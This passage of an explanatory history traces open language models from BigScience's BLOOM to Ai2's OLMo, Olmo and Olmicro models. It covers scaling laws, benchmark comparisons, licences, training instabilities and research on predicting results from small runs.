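Later in March 2022, after BLOOM's training had begun, DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws, known as the Chinchilla laws after the model they trained to test them. These laws imply that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas BLOOM was trained on about two. Le Scao and colleagues write that the new laws would have suggested about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for BigScience's budget. By that standard, BLOOM was more than three times too large and was trained on far too little text.

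Part of the disagreement came from how researchers measured the losses. During training, the adjustments to the parameters shrink according to a schedule. Partway through a long run, the adjustments are still large, and the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. Fits based on such measurements therefore underestimate what a model can learn from a given amount of text. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this and that their law therefore reproduced the older results.

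They argue that they could hardly have followed the new advice even if they had known it, because there was not enough good multilingual text. ROOTS, the corpus that BigScience built for BLOOM, held about 341 billion tokens, so training on a trillion would have meant going through it almost three times. This argument holds if repetition is ruled out. The only way to use the remaining compute is then to train a larger model, and the same formula gives about 190 billion parameters. But the October paper doesn't test how much repetition would have hurt, and BigScience did accept some in response to Chinchilla, extending the run by 25 billion tokens of repeated text, to 366 billion.

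The defence also leaves out the hardware needed to use the model. BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, so just loading them at full precision requires five A100s with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 50 billion parameters would need about 100 gigabytes, or two such GPUs. The difference matters to researchers without a large company's resources.

### How BLOOM compared in 2022

The closest comparison was OPT-175B, a mostly English model of almost the same size that Meta released in 2022. On English comprehension tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when the prompt included no worked examples, and as well or better when it included one. They take this as a sign that training on many languages had not hurt BLOOM's performance in English. The evidence is weak, because on most of these tasks both models' average scores were close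 to what guessing would produce.

BLOOM compared less favourably on HELM, a broader English benchmark from Stanford, where each model was given five examples. It was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT and several newer models. This fits the small multilingual trial, in which English accuracy also fell. English made up about 30% of BLOOM's training text, or about 110 billion tokens, while GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens that were mostly English.

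BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, an EleutherAI model with 20 billion parameters, solved 15.4%, and Codex, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model specialised for code, solved 28.8%. BLOOM did better than OPT at summarising texts in several languages, as expected from its training data.

Translation tested the reason for choosing more tokens over more parameters. With one example in the prompt, BLOOM often matched or beat M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation. From Swahili into English, BLOOM scored 37.4 and M2M-100 scored 30.4 on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, even though Swahili made up only about 0.015% of ROOTS. From English into Swahili, BLOOM did worse than M2M-100, scoring 20.5 to its 26.9. Yoruba had less than half as much text in ROOTS as Swahili, and both models' translations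 from Yoruba into English were too poor to be useful, with scores of 4.1 for BLOOM and 4.2 for M2M-100.

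## From BLOOM to OLMo, 2022–2026

In autumn 2022, a few months after BLOOM's release, researchers at Ai2 asked the chipmaker AMD to help them train BLOOM on another 300 billion tokens. Dirk Groeneveld, who ran the engineering for the later OLMo project, and Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who ran its data work, told the story to Interconnects, a newsletter by their colleague Nathan Lambert. The transcript attributes this memory to Groeneveld, but the software that generated it often mislabelled the speakers, so the interview is better evidence of what the group remembered than of who said what.

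The extra training would have taken about four-fifths as much compute as BLOOM's original run. It would have raised BLOOM from about two tokens per parameter to nearly four, still far below the optimum of 20 under the Chinchilla laws. AMD didn't answer until a month or two after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it said it wanted to start. By then, the leads recalled, training BLOOM further "wasn't that cool anymore". On 2 February 2023, 40 to 50 Ai2 researchers met for half a day to plan a language model of their own, which became OLMo.

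This abandoned plan is the most concrete link between the two projects. Beltagy was at Ai2 and had just co-supervised the October paper, so he would have been an obvious person to propose the plan, but the leads don't credit it to anyone.

The Ai2 group, new to training at this scale, also learned from BLOOM's public training records. BigScience and Meta's OPT team had each published hundreds of pages on what can go wrong in pretraining, and the group used both. The leads spoke more warmly of OPT's logs than of BLOOM's. In *OLMo*, Ai2's launch post of early 2024, the team said it had taken "particular inspiration" from BLOOM and from Pythia, a suite of models that EleutherAI built for studying how training proceeds. But the post lists Pythia, MPT, Falcon and Llama, and not BLOOM, as benchmarks throughout the project. The leads recalled that they originally aimed to recreate Meta's first LLaMA,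 whose smallest version had 7 billion parameters.

In its July 2023 newsletter, Ai2 (2023) named Beltagy and Groeneveld as OLMo's research and engineering leads. The two had just discussed what it means to open-source a language model, and what new research this allows, on the NLP Highlights podcast episode *Building an open source LM, with Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld* (2023). In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers need full access to language models to study their strengths, weaknesses, biases and risks. They argued that companies had stopped disclosing how they built the best models as language models became more commercially valuable. This is close to BigScience's case for BLOOM, but the paper has 43 authors, so it isn't evidence of Beltagy's views in particular.

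### What the two projects released

Groeneveld and colleagues describe Pythia and BLOOM as the most open of the earlier models, because their developers had released training code, checkpoints and data. OLMo mostly extended that practice.

OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, held 2.67 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as BigScience's ROOTS. About four-fifths came from web pages, and the rest was code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. Ai2 released the corpus together with the software that built it. Anyone can also reconstruct the contents and order of the training batches. Ai2 published more than 500 checkpoints for each base model, one for every thousand training steps, or about 4 billion tokens. A researcher can therefore look up when the model first trained on a fact and test whether the next checkpoint has learned it. Ai2 also released training metrics, but the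 launch post listed the full logs as still to come.

The team also tested OLMo at each of these thousand-step intervals, using zero-shot tasks in much the same format as the EAI harness BigScience had used for its trials. They used the results to choose the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and data mixture. They picked tasks that gave useful signals throughout training, much as BigScience had made its trial models big enough to score above chance.

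The licences differ more sharply. BigScience wrote its own for BLOOM, which lets anyone use the model free of charge but forbids 13 kinds of use, including giving medical advice and generating text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions. Ai2 released OLMo's code, weights and checkpoints under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no such limits. BigScience's restrictions give it legal grounds to object to harmful uses, but every user has to work out whether a project is allowed, and the licence doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on use.

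BigScience relied on hundreds of volunteers, whereas OLMo started as a side project for Ai2 staff who were already committed to other work that year. AMD's first grant was 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that was still being set up. When a run failed there, the team often couldn't tell whether their code or the machine had caused it.

The OLMo team trained the 7-billion-parameter model once on LUMI and again on a cluster owned by the company MosaicML, to check that their code worked on both AMD and Nvidia chips. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models scored almost the same. BigScience's trials included no similar check of how much results vary by chance.

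### A much smaller model trained on much more text

| | BLOOM | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Causal decoder | Causal decoder |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 2.46 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 2 | About 350 |
| Position of tokens | ALiBi | Rotary |
| Activation function | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Languages | 46, plus 13 for programming | English, plus code |
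| Vocabulary | About 250,000 tokens | 50,280 tokens |

Training OLMo took roughly a quarter of BLOOM's compute, by the usual estimate. The team trained a smaller model on more text, going far beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the resources needed to run the model afterwards. OLMo's weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so the model fits on one GPU, while BLOOM needs at least five large ones. This is a big advantage for a project meant to let academics experiment.

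Two of OLMo's design choices fit the findings of BigScience's trials. Le Scao and colleagues had recommended SwiGLU for future models, and OLMo used it. The OLMo team also rounded the width of the SwiGLU network up to 11,008, a multiple of 128, which avoids the kind of awkward width that had slowed BigScience's version. But Groeneveld and colleagues credit LLaMA and Google's PaLM for SwiGLU, and LLaMA for the approximate width. There is no evidence that they took either choice from BigScience.

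OLMo's use of rotary embeddings is stronger evidence that the results did not carry over, because ALiBi had clearly beaten rotary embeddings in the trials of Beltagy's own group. The OLMo paper again cites LLaMA, PaLM and others. By 2023, rotary embeddings had worked in these models at far larger scales than 1.3 billion parameters, which may reasonably have outweighed a single small trial.

OLMo's training also bears on BigScience's argument that it had too little multilingual text to follow the Chinchilla laws. Some OLMo models trained on part of their data twice. Groeneveld and colleagues expected this to do no harm, citing a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff, who had worked on BLOOMZ and also co-wrote the OLMo paper. The study found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. BigScience could not have known this in early 2022, and the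 study used English text and models of up to 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how repetition would affect rare languages. But it makes a smaller BLOOM, trained on a trillion tokens in almost three passes through ROOTS, look much more feasible than Le Scao and colleagues suggested.

OLMo 7B averaged 69.3% on eight zero-shot tasks, compared with 69.6% for the first LLaMA of the same size, 70.5% for Llama 2 and 63.0% for Pythia, the most comparable fully open model. OLMo was also behind Llama 2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, but a fully open model had now come close to Meta's models on most tasks.

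### The fault that short trials missed

Before training starts, developers give every parameter a random starting value, a step called initialization. The OLMo team borrowed its method from OpenLM, another open project. In this method, the typical size of the values depends on the network's width and the layer's depth. The leads told Interconnects that they had tested it for 100 to 200 billion tokens and it did better than the alternative. It stayed better for a long time, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained successfully, although training became less steady after about 2 trillion tokens. In early 2024 the team tried to train a 70-billion-parameter model with the same initialization, but the model stopped improving at around 1.3 trillion tokens.

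BigScience's standard trials, at 112 billion tokens, would have missed this too. BLOOM was less exposed to such surprises, at least in the length of training, because its final run was only about three times as long as a trial, while OLMo 7B's was more than 12 times as long as the longest of these tests. A short trial covers less of the final run when developers train a model of a given size on more text.

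The team began by looking for warning signs in the failed run and found two. The loss spiked more and more often, though it recovered quickly each time, and the gradient norm grew slowly. The gradient lists how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and its norm measures the overall magnitude of those values. Whenever the norm reached about 0.4, training broke down. Lowering the learning rate or processing more text per step only delayed the breakdown.

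Testing fixes on the 70-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. But both symptoms also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model, even though it trained well, so the team could change a setting, run the small model for about 12 hours and check whether the spikes and the growth had decreased. The team still relied on small runs, but was now measuring the causes of trouble instead of comparing the scores of different versions.

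They also needed a stable model for comparison and chose LLM360's Amber, which had neither problem. Its developers had published their data and settings, so the Ai2 team could change one or two things at a time until they found which differences mattered. A model released only as weights would have been much less useful. Other ideas came from a paper on embedding size and from conversations with Meta researchers who had struggled with an unstable model called Chameleon.

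For OLMo 2, the team replaced the initialization with a simpler one that draws every value from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The leads called this the biggest difference from the first OLMo. The team also normalized the queries and keys before attention compares them. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), this keeps the attention scores from growing too large, and Olmo 3 retained it. The leads suspected that some of their fixes were unnecessary and slightly reduced performance, and they hoped to remove those later. BigScience had the same doubt about BLOOM's extra normalization but had no second run in which to resolve it.

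### How often a small run picks the right option

In April 2025, Ian Magnusson and others at Ai2 published DataDecide, a study of how well small runs predict which training data will be best for a larger model. They trained models of various sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, using up to 100 billion tokens and three random seeds per setting. For pairs of corpora, they then checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one.

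Using small models of 150 million parameters, the researchers correctly predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried eight methods based on scaling laws, which extrapolate from several sizes, but none led to better decisions for the same compute. Replacing accuracy with a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives the correct answer, helped more. A small model may gradually give the right answer more probability long before it starts choosing it. With such measures, the researchers could predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU, using only 0.01% of the large models' compute.

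This supports BigScience's basic approach but also shows how risky it was. One choice in five was wrong even though the larger models were only about seven times the size of the small ones. BLOOM was about 135 times the size of its standard trial models. BigScience also relied on average accuracy rather than the finer measures. DataDecide compared only training data, in runs of up to 100 billion tokens, so it could not have revealed a fault like OLMo's initialization.

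### Olmo after Beltagy

Ai2 released OLMo 2 in November 2024. Groeneveld led the pretraining, Soldaini and Lo led the data work, and Lambert did much of the post-training, the finetuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In March 2025 Ai2 released a version with 32 billion parameters, which it described as the first fully open model to outperform OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a suite of academic benchmarks.

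Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced the next generation in November 2025, which kept rotary embeddings. Hanna Hajishirzi by then co-led the project. Google later repeated pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter version on its own chips and software, a demanding test of whether Ai2 had published enough for others to reproduce its work. Outside researchers have also used the data and checkpoints to investigate problems that weights alone would not reveal. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives the example of a study that found that paraphrased copies of test questions in Olmo 3's training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is.

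In March 2026 Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, which departs from the ordinary Transformer that BLOOM and the earlier OLMo models shared. Some of its layers use attention, while others are recurrent, meaning they process tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Attention can retrieve exact details from earlier in a text, but it needs more memory as the text grows. According to Ai2, Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 7B with 49% fewer training tokens. Beltagy is not among the paper's 22 authors, the first of whom is William Merrill, who had also worked on the first OLMo.

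Most of the people who had led OLMo then left. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Hajishirzi was going to Microsoft, and that Ai2's main funder was expected to favour applied AI over open foundation models. By May, GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reported that Groeneveld, Soldaini and Lo had gone there too. Lambert also left, as he explained in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, but Noah Smith, a senior research director, stayed.

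Ai2 has continued to train Olmo models from scratch, which these changes had put in question. In October 2026 it wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training", with a hybrid design that also sends each token through only some of the model's components. On 30 November it released Olmicro, a suite of five small hybrid models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The largest trained for about a week on 128 GPUs, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. That run used roughly a fifth of BLOOM's compute.

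Olmicro has no positional embeddings. BigScience's trials had suggested that a model can do nearly as well without them, thanks to the causal mask. Olmicro also gets information about order from its recurrent layers, which make up four-fifths of the total and process tokens one after another. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that leaving out positional embeddings makes it easier to extend the models to long texts, in this case up to 64,000 tokens.

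The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 also published the logs and a set of shorter architecture experiments so that others can compare design choices under matched conditions. Ai2 presents Olmicro as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU.
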